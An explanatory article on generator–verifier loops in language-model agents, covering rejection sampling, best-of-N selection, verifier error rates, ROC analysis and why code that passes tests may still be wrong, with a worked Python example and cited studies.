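# Generator–verifier loops in language-model agents and what they guarantee about output quality

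## What a generator–verifier loop is

A generator–verifier loop is a procedure in which one component, the generator, produces candidate answers to a task and another, the verifier, determines which to keep. In current AI systems the generator is usually a large language model. The verifier can be a suite of software tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a model trained to score answers, or a second language model acting as a critic. When the verifier rejects a candidate, the system starts over or revises the rejected candidate, and repeats this until a candidate passes or the system reaches a preset limit.

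A generator–verifier loop works because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, it is hard to find the factors of a very large number but easy to check two proposed factors by multiplying them. A generator that is right one time in ten can therefore still be useful if the verifier reliably picks out the correct answer. Most verifiers used in practice make mistakes, though, so a loop can return a wrong answer.

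Automated program repair used generator–verifier loops before language models did. Systems such as GenProg searched through variants of a faulty program, using tests to guide the search. Two papers set the pattern for language models. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each of several thousand school problems, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model to predict the label. On a new problem, the system drew 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Results got worse beyond 400 solutions per problem, probably because a larger pool holds more wrong solutions that happen to score well. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) ran the generated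 programs instead of training a model to judge them. Their system sampled up to millions of programs per contest problem and discarded the roughly 99% that failed the example tests in the problem statement. It then grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten to the hidden tests.

By 2026, coding agents ordinarily worked in this loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a cycle of gathering context, taking action and verifying results. For example, an agent asked to fix failing tests might run the suite, read the errors, edit the source files and run the suite again. Anthropic's *Best practices* advises users to supply a pass-or-fail check, such as a test suite or a build, so that the agent can iterate until the check passes.

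### The loop step by step

The loop takes a task and a budget, which may be a number of candidates, a time limit or a sum of money.

1. Propose: the generator produces a candidate from the task description and any feedback from earlier rounds.
2. Check: the verifier examines the candidate and returns a verdict or a score, sometimes with an error message.
3. Accept: if the result satisfies the selection rule, return the candidate and stop.
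4. Resample or repair: otherwise, while budget remains, go back to step 1. Resampling starts afresh from the original task. Repairing gives the generator the rejected candidate along with the verifier's message.
5. Give up: when the budget ends, stop and report failure, or return the best candidate so far.

The verifier may be ordinary program logic or another model. Afoud and Wu (2026) call the first a gate and the second a judge in *VReAct*, a design for agents with built-in checks. A gate always gives the same verdict on the same candidate, but it misses any fault outside the condition it tests.

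The selection rule uses the verifier's verdicts to decide what the loop returns. Rejection sampling draws candidates until the verifier accepts one and returns it. Best-of-N draws a fixed number N of candidates and returns the one with the highest score, as Cobbe and colleagues did. When every candidate is bad, rejection sampling can return nothing, while best-of-N still returns one of them.

When a loop resamples from the same prompt, the candidates are independent, so simple probability describes them well. A repaired candidate depends on the one before it, and the revision can break something that worked.

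According to Anthropic's *Agent loop*, the company's agent stops when the model replies without calling a tool, so by default the generator's own output ends the loop. Developers can also cap the number of turns or the spending, and a run that hits a cap ends with an error result.

### A bug that passes its tests

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a Python function that takes two lists and returns their common elements, sorted and without repeats. The agent has three tests to run. Its first candidate goes through the first list and keeps whatever also occurs in the second:

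```python
return [x for x in l1 if x in l2]
```

The test runner reports a failure: for the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], the test expected [2, 3] and the function returned [3, 2]. This is far more informative than a bare "wrong". The function found the right elements, and only their order is at fault. So the agent adds a sort. Since the request also rules out repeats, it passes the sorted list through a set, a Python type that drops duplicates:

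```python
shared = sorted(x for x in l1 if x in l2)
return list(set(shared))
```

All three tests now pass, and the loop returns the function. The last row below shows an input that was not among the tests.

| First list | Second list | Expected | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [ ] | [ ] | [ ] | [ ] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [3, 2] | [2, 3] |
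| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [4, 3, 2] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] | [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [6, 8, 1] | [8, 1, 6] |

The second candidate is wrong because a Python set does not preserve order, so the last line can undo the sort. It passed the tests by luck. The standard Python interpreter places small whole numbers in a small set by their remainder on division by eight, so 2, 3 and 4 come out in order, but 8, with remainder zero, comes out ahead of 1 and 6. The tests include an 8, but never in both lists at once. None of the three inputs repeats an element, so a function that did not remove duplicates would also pass. The inputs are also too short to reveal that this candidate becomes very slow on long lists.

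The first candidate in this example is invented, but the final mistake is real. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports it in a program that ChatGPT wrote for a problem in HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python exercises. The program passed the exercise's own tests. Liu and colleagues found the mistake by generating many more inputs and comparing each output with that of a reference solution.

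Larger repairs follow a similar pattern. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to fix a documentation tool and first edited a parser unrelated to the fault. A generated test then printed the malformed text, which led the agent to the right file. The final patch still contained the first edit, but it passed the official tests because none of them checked for unnecessary changes.

### Right and wrong, accepted and rejected

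A few quantities describe how such a loop performs on a given task. Suppose a generator writes 100 candidates for one task, and someone with perfect knowledge sorts them. The numbers are invented:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The chance p that a single candidate is correct is 20 in 100, or 0.2. The true-accept rate T, which is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, is 18 in 20, or 0.9. The false-accept rate F, which is the chance that it accepts a wrong one, is 8 in 80, or 0.1.

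*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that reject correct code because they depend on an incidental feature of the reference solution, such as the wording of a message, that an equally good fix may not share. F depends on both the verifier and the generator. With the three list tests above, F will be low for a generator whose errors are mostly unsorted lists and high for one that often finishes with a set.

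Of the 26 accepted candidates, 18 are correct, or 69%. This share is called the precision ceiling because drawing more candidates from the same generator does not raise it. A published "false positive rate" may be the share of accepted candidates that are wrong (8 in 26 in the table, or 31%) rather than F (10%). Li and colleagues use the phrase this way. They inspected one passing program for each of 50 problems that their model had apparently solved. With tests collected from existing sources, about 12 per problem, 62% of those programs were wrong. After they generated more tests, for an average of about 204 per problem, and removed problems with too few, the figure was 4%.

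Coverage, also called pass@N, is the chance that at least one of N candidates is correct, whether or not the loop picks it. For independent samples on one task, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single sample is correct. With p = 0.2, ten samples give a coverage of 0.89.

Coverage on a benchmark is an average across tasks, so it can hide large differences between them. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports results from repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues. One attempt per issue solved 15.9% of the issues, and with 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt succeeded on 56%. If every issue had the same chance of success per attempt, p = 0.159, then 25 attempts would already have covered nearly 99%. So p must vary widely between issues and be close to zero for many of them. "Solved" here means that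 a candidate passed the repository's tests, so the 56% may include false accepts.

An oracle verifier accepts every correct candidate (T = 1) and no wrong ones (F = 0). With an oracle, the success rate of rejection sampling over N candidates equals the coverage. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) use a looser definition that requires only F = 0, on the grounds that a loop can make up for wrongly rejected candidates by drawing more. That is mostly right, but wrong rejections still lower the success rate for a given number of samples. If T = 0.9 and F = 0, ten samples from the generator in the table succeed with probability 0.86 instead of 0.89. If the verifier rejects every correct solution to some task, no number of samples will help, though Stroebl and colleagues doubt that this happens much in practice.

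### Three meanings of "guarantee"

A claim that a loop "guarantees" its results can mean that the loop terminates, that its output passes the verifier's check, or that its output is what the user wanted. These are separate properties, and the evidence for each is different.

Termination is the easiest property to guarantee. A finite budget is enough, whatever the model does, as long as the system is allowed to give up. Afoud and Wu build on this by requiring every run to end in either an accepted answer or an abstention that names the failed check. In their pilot study with a small model, two versions of an agent without verifiers answered none of ten questions, and every run ended at a step cap or token limit. A version with verifiers answered eight and abstained on two. The study included only 47 runs over five distinct questions. It also combined the checks with other loop controls, so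 it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the checks.

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, prove the stronger claim that a loop will end in acceptance. They model a program-verification pipeline with four stages, from writing the code to running an automatic solver, and assume that each attempt at a stage succeeds with a fixed probability δ, independently of earlier attempts. One stage then takes 1/δ attempts on average and all four take 4/δ, or about 13 attempts if δ is 0.3. The chance of never finishing is zero. The mathematics is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption, and a model that keeps making the same mistake has no fixed δ above zero. The paper's 90,000 trials are simulations that draw waiting times from the same formula, so their close agreement with the theorem is little evidence about real models. Results from Brown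 and colleagues suggest how badly the assumption can fail. Models from the small, older Pythia family solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 samples per problem. Their chance of success may not have been exactly zero, but it was too small to be useful.

If the selection rule returns only accepted candidates and the check really ran, the output passes the check. Neither condition always holds. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of early repair systems in which some archived patches failed the tests they had supposedly passed. In one setup, the patched PHP interpreter was used in judging its own tests. A stopping rule can also override the check. Claude Code lets users install a script that blocks the agent from finishing until a check passes, but according to Anthropic, the program ends the turn anyway after eight consecutive blocks. This is a sensible way to prevent endless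 loops, but it means a run can end without the output passing the check.

An output that passes the verifier may still not meet the user's intent. In the list example, the loop stopped after two candidates and returned a function that passed every test but does not reliably sort. Researchers on program repair call such a result "plausible", meaning that it passes a particular test suite, and reserve "correct" for code that meets the requirement on all the inputs it should handle.

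This gap can arise in two ways. Tests can sample too few inputs, as in the list example, where the request included the word "sorted" but the tests did not enforce it. Tests can also be written at the wrong level. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, which returned 0 instead of n for the sum of all entries of an n-by-n identity matrix. An agent's first patch corrected the individual entries, but the sum still did not simplify to n. A test of the entries alone would have accepted this patch. The patch went back for repair only because a check of the full sum failed.

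In other cases, the requirement is missing from the specification, which states what the output must do. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) considers patches that follow the prompt and pass the tests but break an unwritten business rule. An expert in the field may spot the violation at once. More tests of the written requirements will not reveal it, and a better generator will avoid it only by chance.

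*Decided or Open?* (2026) notes that generated tests can show that a patch is wrong, but passing them does not show that it is correct. Adding the input [6, 8, 1] to the list tests would make the loop reject the faulty function, and the agent would probably repair it in one more round. The user would then know that the new version works on four inputs instead of three. OpenAI's *Best practices* for its coding agent, Codex, lists running the tests and confirming that the behaviour matches the request as separate items. Users can also ask the agent to confirm the behaviour, but whatever does the confirming is another verifier with its own T and F.

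## Sampling until a candidate passes

The simplest loop samples new candidates until the verifier accepts one, without repairing rejected ones. It can fail because the budget runs out before the verifier accepts anything or because the verifier accepts a wrong candidate. More sampling fixes only the first problem.

### The success formula

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how often this loop succeeds. Suppose the system draws N candidates for one task and returns one of the accepted candidates, picked at random. If the verifier accepts none, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure. For a single candidate, let

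- a = Tp, the chance that the candidate is correct and the verifier accepts it;
- s = Tp + F(1 − p), the chance that the verifier accepts it, rightly or wrongly.

Picking at random among the accepted candidates amounts to shuffling all N and taking the first accepted one. The candidates are independent draws from the same generator, so the shuffle makes no difference, and the system could just as well take them in the order they arrived. The chance that the verifier rejects the first k − 1 candidates and that the k-th is both correct and accepted is (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding this up for k from 1 to N gives a geometric series, whose sum is

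**success after N samples = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)**

The factor in the right-hand brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The chance of success therefore rises towards a/s, the precision ceiling, which does not depend on N.

Rejection sampling with a cap of N draws has the same success rate as drawing all N candidates and then returning an accepted one, but it can stop early because it returns the first accepted candidate. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, stopping at the first acceptance gave about the same success rate with 5–25% less computation.

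The derivation assumes that, for a given task, the candidates are independent and share the same p, T and F. Fresh samples from a fixed prompt satisfy this, even if the generator writes the same program twice. The assumption fails if the prompt includes earlier attempts, if the system removes duplicates before choosing, or if one fault in the test environment affects many candidates.

The formula applies to each task separately, and the benchmark score is the average of the per-task results. Putting an average p into the formula overstates success, as it did for coverage on SWE-bench Lite. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves problems from the MATH mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. Putting that average into the formula would give 96% coverage after ten attempts. Iyengar finds 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

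The formula predicts real loops fairly well when it accounts for differences between tasks. Iyengar estimated p and the verifier's error rates from a few dozen samples per CodeContests problem, then predicted success for up to 8,192 samples. The predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average, which is useful but not very precise, since the models never solved most of these problems.

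### Why hard tasks suffer most

The table below applies the formula to three cases, all with T = 0.9. The first is the example from the previous section, in which p = 0.2 and F = 0.1. The second has a stricter verifier, and the third has a harder task.

| Samples | p = 0.2, F = 0.1 | p = 0.2, F = 0.01 | p = 0.01, F = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 54% | 62% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 66% | 84% | 5.7% |
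| 20 | 69% | 94% | 7.5% |
| Ceiling | 69% | 96% | 8.3% |

With one sample, F doesn't affect the success rate, because a wrong candidate is a failure whether or not the verifier accepts it. The verifier lowers success slightly, from 20% to 18%, because it rejects some correct candidates and there is no second attempt. Iyengar finds a larger loss for a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of real software issues. The agent resolved 32.5% of the issues in single attempts, but only 25.1% after a model-based verifier filtered its patches. Filtering may still be worthwhile there, since it also withholds many wrong patches.

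After 20 samples, the first loop is within a fraction of a percentage point of its ceiling, so further sampling can add almost nothing. Cutting F to a tenth raises the ceiling from 69% to 96%.

On the harder task, the original verifier gives a ceiling of only 8%. The reason is clearest in terms of odds. Among accepted candidates, the ratio of correct to wrong is

**p/(1 − p) × T/F**

By Bayes' rule, acceptance by the verifier in the first and third cases multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by T/F = 9. On the easier task, the generator produces one correct candidate for every four wrong ones, so the odds that an accepted candidate is correct are 9 to 4. On the harder task, the generator's odds are 1 to 99, so the odds after acceptance are still only 1 to 11. For the same reason, a positive result from a good medical test for a very rare disease is usually a false alarm. To reach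 a ceiling of 90% on the harder task, the verifier would need an F of about 0.001.

The odds also show that rejecting correct candidates can lower the ceiling. If F is zero, a low T only slows the loop down, but if F is above zero, halving T lowers the ceiling exactly as much as doubling F. Such rejections are common in some benchmarks. Brown and colleagues ran the solutions that CodeContests lists as correct against its own tests, and for 35 of 122 problems, at least one solution failed. Some of the problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one.

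Hard tasks may lower T as well as p. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models judged answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The models accepted correct answers less often on harder problems, but their rate of rejecting wrong answers showed no consistent trend with difficulty.

### Coverage and selection

Coverage, by contrast, approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, as long as p is above zero. On the harder task in the table, coverage is 99% with 500 samples, but the loop returns a correct answer only 8% of the time.

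Much of the interest in repeated sampling came from coverage curves that Brown and colleagues published in 2024. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and found that coverage kept rising across most models and tasks. On CodeContests, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1%. For many models, coverage c after k samples roughly followed c = exp(αk^β), with fitted α and β. Average coverage rises more slowly than the exponential formula for a single problem predicts, again because p is tiny on some problems.

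The results suggested that cheap models could stand in for expensive ones. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11 in total, while one attempt per issue by GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. But the 29.6% is coverage, the share of issues for which at least one attempt passed the benchmark's hidden tests. A user without those tests would have five patches and no sure way to tell which to keep.

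The gap between producing a correct answer and picking it out is widest in mathematics, where there is often no automatic check. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, Brown and colleagues report that coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. They measured this by comparing each answer with the answer key, which a deployed system would not have. A common substitute is majority voting, which returns the most frequent final answer. Iyengar finds that its accuracy stays near 43% on the same released samples. Brown and colleagues report slightly lower figures for their selection methods, which included majority voting and choosing by a trained model's score. Their largest improvement between 100 and 10,000 samples was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

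Majority voting levels off because extra samples only make it more certain which answer is most common. If the generator's most common answer to a problem is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong. A correct answer that appears three times in 10,000 samples counts toward coverage but has no chance of winning the vote.

Even the 98% may overstate the model's ability. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, suspect that part of the rise in coverage comes from benchmarks whose answers cluster on a few common values, which thousands of guesses will often hit. This probably helps explain why Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solved 0.27% of MATH problems per attempt, reached 57% with 10,000 attempts. There is some evidence that guessing doesn't account for all of the rise. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions with correct final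 answers and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, including most of the solutions to problems the model rarely solved. But these were grade-school problems, where lucky guesses are probably rarer than on MATH.

### Weak models and imperfect tests

Whether sampling can make up for a weak model depends on how high its ceiling is. Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of simple Python exercises. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs for correctness with the much larger test sets Liu and colleagues had built for the same exercises.

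They drew at least 200 samples per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They drew 1,000 per HumanEval task from Command Light, a weak model from Cohere, and many tasks still had no passing program. The other models ranged from early code generators such as CodeGen to GPT-4o.

Models with lower single-attempt accuracy had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. For many of the weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. Such a model cannot match one attempt by GPT-4o with any number of samples, because it would fall short even if it eventually produced a passing program for every task.

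Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks analyzed and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong. In one example, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and CodeGen's program also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Wrong programs that passed also broke instructions about naming, comments and line length more often than correct programs did, which neither test set measured.

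The basic argument does not depend on which models are used, but the measurements are dated. When Stroebl and colleagues presented the paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, their strongest model, GPT-4o, was about two years old. Current models solve nearly all exercises of this kind at the first attempt. People also wrote the original tests, while a coding agent often has to rely on tests that a model wrote. Those tests may miss different errors, and they may also reject correct programs, which the experiment ruled out by design.

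*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion on harder problems. It tested Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, on programming-contest problems that the model solved less than 70% of the time. The experiment compared the benchmark's real tests with artificial verifiers that rejected none, a quarter, half or three quarters of the wrong programs. Drawing more samples helped rejection sampling mainly when the verifier was strong, as the formula predicts. A verifier that accepts everything has T = F = 1, so its ceiling is p. One that accepts every correct program and rejects three quarters of the wrong ones has a ceiling of 50% when p = 0.2.

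### When wrong answers have a cost

The analysis so far treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. In practice, a bug that passes the tests can do more harm than a reported failure. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer is worth −c.

In the running example, extra samples replace empty results with answers, at a fixed ratio of 9 correct to 4 wrong. With five samples, the loop returns a correct answer 54% of the time, a wrong one 24% of the time and nothing 22% of the time. Accepting an answer gains more than it loses on average if c is below 2.25. For a single task with known error rates and free sampling, there is therefore no reason to stop at five or ten samples. The loop should continue until a candidate passes if c is below 2.25, and should not run at all if c is higher.

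A real loop runs on a mixture of easy and hard tasks that aren't labeled by difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues show how this makes a small number of samples best. In their simple model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of the tasks are easy, with a probability p = 0.87 that a candidate is correct, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The verifier passes every correct candidate (T = 1) and a quarter of the incorrect ones (F = 0.25), so the ceiling on accuracy is 96% for easy tasks and 37% for hard ones.

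Easy tasks usually produce a passing program on the first attempt. After one rejection, 83% of the tasks still running are hard, and after two rejections 97% are. A program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, but one that first passes on the third is correct only 42% of the time. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, a third attempt does more harm than good on average, so the best policy is to give up after two.

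The experiment with real samples gave similar results. Stroebl and colleagues took 200 programs per HumanEval task, shuffled their order 1,000 times, and computed the average reward for every cap up to 200. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a correct one, the best cap was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, the best cap was zero, meaning that the model was not worth using with that verifier. These results ignore the cost of computation, which would lower the best cap further.

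The size of the effect varied between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong answers rose only slowly with more attempts, so the best cap on attempts was much higher at low values of c. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive explanation for the difference. They also do not estimate c for any real use, and it must vary enormously. A developer who reviews every patch loses a few minutes to a bad one, whereas a security hole that reaches users could do far more harm than the patch did good. For an unattended agent, a long series of rejections is a good reason to report failure, even if the budget allows more attempts.

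### Why better models get more errors past the tests

Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models have higher "false positive rates". Iyengar reanalysed their released samples and found that false positive rates rise with a model's ability, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models by this rate on HumanEval gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Iyengar presents the result as a replication, although it shows the opposite trend.

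Both results can be true because the papers use the phrase in different senses. Stroebl and colleagues mean the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar means F. The table below shows how these two measures can diverge for 1,000 programs from each of two models. The values of F are the lowest and highest that Iyengar reports. The accuracies are invented, and the example assumes that every correct program passes.

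| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 14 | 31 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass (F) | 1.5% | 31% |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

The strong model's mistakes are about 20 times as likely to pass, but it makes so few that its passing programs are still more likely to be correct. In the odds formula, F rises with ability, but p/(1 − p) rises faster.

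It makes sense that F should rise. A weak model's wrong program often crashes or does something unrelated to the task, and almost any test catches that. When a strong model goes wrong, it is more likely to have the main idea right and miss an unusual input. Zhou and colleagues find the same pattern when language models do the checking: as generators improved, the verifiers rejected a much smaller share of their wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of their correct ones.

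The effect partly compensates for a weak generator, since its errors are easier to filter out. Zhou and colleagues found that filtering with GPT-4o as the verifier closed about three quarters of the accuracy gap between a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and the 27-billion-parameter version. In the HumanEval experiments, the effect was too small to bring many of the weaker models up to GPT-4o's level.

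A developer who moves a loop to a better model should therefore expect fewer wrong answers overall, but the tests may not catch the same share of them, so the developer has to measure F again with the new generator. If the verifier gives a score, adjusting the acceptance threshold can help. Iyengar compared two Llama models under 19 scoring models. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19. After he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, they did so under only 9, which is no more than chance. A pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to adjust, so catching the subtler errors requires better tests.

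## Choosing by score and checking more than once

Many verifiers return a score instead of a verdict. A reward model might give one candidate 0.83 and another 0.41, and a language model acting as a critic might give them 8 and 5 out of 10. Rejection sampling needs a threshold to turn these scores into verdicts, while best-of-N only compares the scores with each other.

### The ROC curve

Each threshold has a true-accept rate T and a false-accept rate F, and raising the threshold lowers both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these rates for every threshold, with F on the horizontal axis and T on the vertical. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is too strict for anything to pass, to the top right, where everything passes. Random scores give the diagonal T = F, and useful scores give a curve above it.

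Acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by T/F, which is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the chosen point on the graph. If the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right, this line never gets flatter as a stricter threshold moves the point towards the origin. In that case, a stricter threshold never lowers the precision ceiling. It requires more samples, though, since the average number of draws needed for an acceptance is 1/(Tp + F(1 − p)).

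Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that accuracy on a given task depends only on p and this curve. Two verifiers with the same curve do equally well, even if one is a small trained model and the other a large model that writes out its reasoning. For rejection sampling without a cap, accuracy is the precision ceiling at the chosen threshold. For best-of-N it is

**accuracy = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫ (1 − s(F))^(N−1) dF**

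where s(F) = T(F)p + F(1 − p) is the chance that a candidate passes the threshold with false-accept rate F, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The second term is the chance that the winner is wrong. Any of the N candidates could be that winner, and each is wrong with probability 1 − p. If a share F of wrong candidates would outscore it, the chance that all N − 1 rivals score lower is (1 − s(F))^(N−1). By definition, that share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the integral averages over it.

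As the threshold rises, T/F approaches m, the slope of the curve at the origin. Both methods therefore approach the same limit:

**limit = mp/(mp + 1 − p)**

With p = 0.2, the limit is 71% for m = 10 and 96% for m = 100. On a harder task with p = 0.01, the same slopes give limits of only 9% and 50%.

Two invented verifiers, A and B, show how a loop approaches this limit. Both have T = 0.9 at F = 0.1, like the verifier in the running example. With a stricter threshold, both have T = 0.5, but F is 0.05 for A and 0.005 for B. Their curves are straight between these points and the corners, so the slope at the origin is 10 for A and 100 for B. The table gives accuracy with p = 0.2.

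| Average samples | A, rejection sampling | A, best-of-N | B, rejection sampling | B, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 37% | 33% | 37% | 34% |
| 4 | 69% | 50% | 70% | 53% |
| 10 | 71% | 67% | 96% | 79% |
| 50 | 71% | 71% | 96% | 96% |

When both methods draw the same number of candidates on average, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N in every row. Dorner and colleagues prove that this holds for any concave curve. Best-of-N always draws all N candidates, even when the first is excellent. Rejection sampling stops early in lucky runs, so it can draw more candidates in unlucky ones.

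Best-of-N has practical advantages over rejection sampling, though. The developer sets the number of samples in advance and can draw them all in parallel. With rejection sampling, the developer controls that number only indirectly, through the threshold, and a single hard task can use a great many samples.

The comparison also changes if the loop's output must stay close to what the generator would normally produce. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*. When the limit on how far the output can shift is tight, returning the first accepted candidate exceeds it, so they propose a variant that sometimes returns rejected candidates. They find that variants of rejection sampling suit tight limits and that best-of-N suits loose ones.

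### Why small budgets are a poor guide

The two verifiers in the table perform almost the same up to four samples, but by ten, one has stopped improving while the other continues to improve. Small budgets use lenient thresholds, so accuracy there depends on the top right of the curve, while at large budgets it depends on the slope at the origin. Dorner and colleagues show that even if we know the top right exactly, we can infer very little about the slope at the origin. Any accuracy observed with rejection sampling up to some budget is consistent with verifiers whose accuracy eventually goes to 0 and with others whose accuracy goes to 100%. If the curve is concave, accuracy cannot fall, but it may stay where it is or rise to 100%.

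Their experiments with real models show the same thing. They sampled 1,000 answers for each of a few problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and had language models score each answer from 0 to 10. On one problem, best-of-N accuracy was almost identical for different verifiers up to N = 3 and then diverged. Across the full GSM8K test set, a 4-billion-parameter verifier matched a 32-billion-parameter one at small budgets and fell behind at larger ones.

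The limit formula assumes that T falls to zero along with F. If some correct candidates outscore every wrong one, T is still positive at F = 0, and a threshold above every wrong candidate's score gives 100% accuracy with a finite average number of draws. With T = 0.1 at that threshold and p = 0.2, the loop needs 50 draws on average. Under the same condition, the accuracy of best-of-N also approaches 100% as N grows.

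It is hard to confirm that a verifier has this property. Even if none of 1,000 wrong candidates passes a threshold, F could be as high as about 0.003. With T = 0.1 and p = 0.2, the ceiling would then be 89% instead of 100%.

Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculate how many samples it takes to measure accuracy reliably at every sampling budget. For 100 questions and budgets up to 64, a standard design needs 192,000 answers to estimate accuracy to within about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. Their own method needed 79,133. Rare answers with very high scores make some of this sampling unavoidable. An answer that appears once in 700 draws hardly affects best-of-2, but it appears in about 9% of pools of 64 and is chosen in all of those pools if it has the top score.

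Most curves are less extreme. Sarkar and Baichoo tested their method on 185 stored sets of scores, and the median curve came within about 3 points of its best value by ten samples. A developer choosing between 10 and 64 samples is therefore often looking for a difference of a few points, which a small test cannot reliably detect.

The top of the score range can also be less reliable than the rest. Iyengar tested Weaver, a score that combines many weak verifiers, on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, choosing the highest-scoring answer gave 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% when model judges chose. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gave about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call.

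### When more samples make the choice worse

Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall beyond 400 samples per problem. On a right-or-wrong task, this can happen only if the ROC curve is not concave. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes a simple way this can happen. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers both follow bell curves, and correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more. A correct answer usually beats a wrong one when they are the only two candidates, but the top score among thousands comes from the extreme end of the range, where wrong answers dominate because their scores vary more. The slope m is then zero, so accuracy eventually falls to zero.

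A rough estimate of where the decline begins follows from how the maximum of n draws grows. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the maximum is about μ + σ√(2 ln n). Setting the maximum for correct answers (c) equal to the maximum for wrong ones (w) gives

**n\* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))**

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, n\* is about 23. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2 instead, n\* is about 270,000. The estimate is this sensitive because the difference in spread is squared inside an exponential. The estimate also ignores p, so it indicates the scale of the turning point rather than the best N.

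Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues had released. Correct answers scored higher on average, and the scores of wrong answers often varied more. They also tested a stopping rule that needs no correctness labels. The rule fits two bell curves to the scores drawn so far and treats the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers. It stops sampling if the other curve is wider and the estimated turning point has passed. With a reward model for which declines were especially common, the rule improved accuracy and used fewer samples on the problems that showed a decline. Elsewhere it did not improve accuracy. The rule assumes that the higher-scoring group is correct, which is least safe on problems where the reward model is badly wrong.

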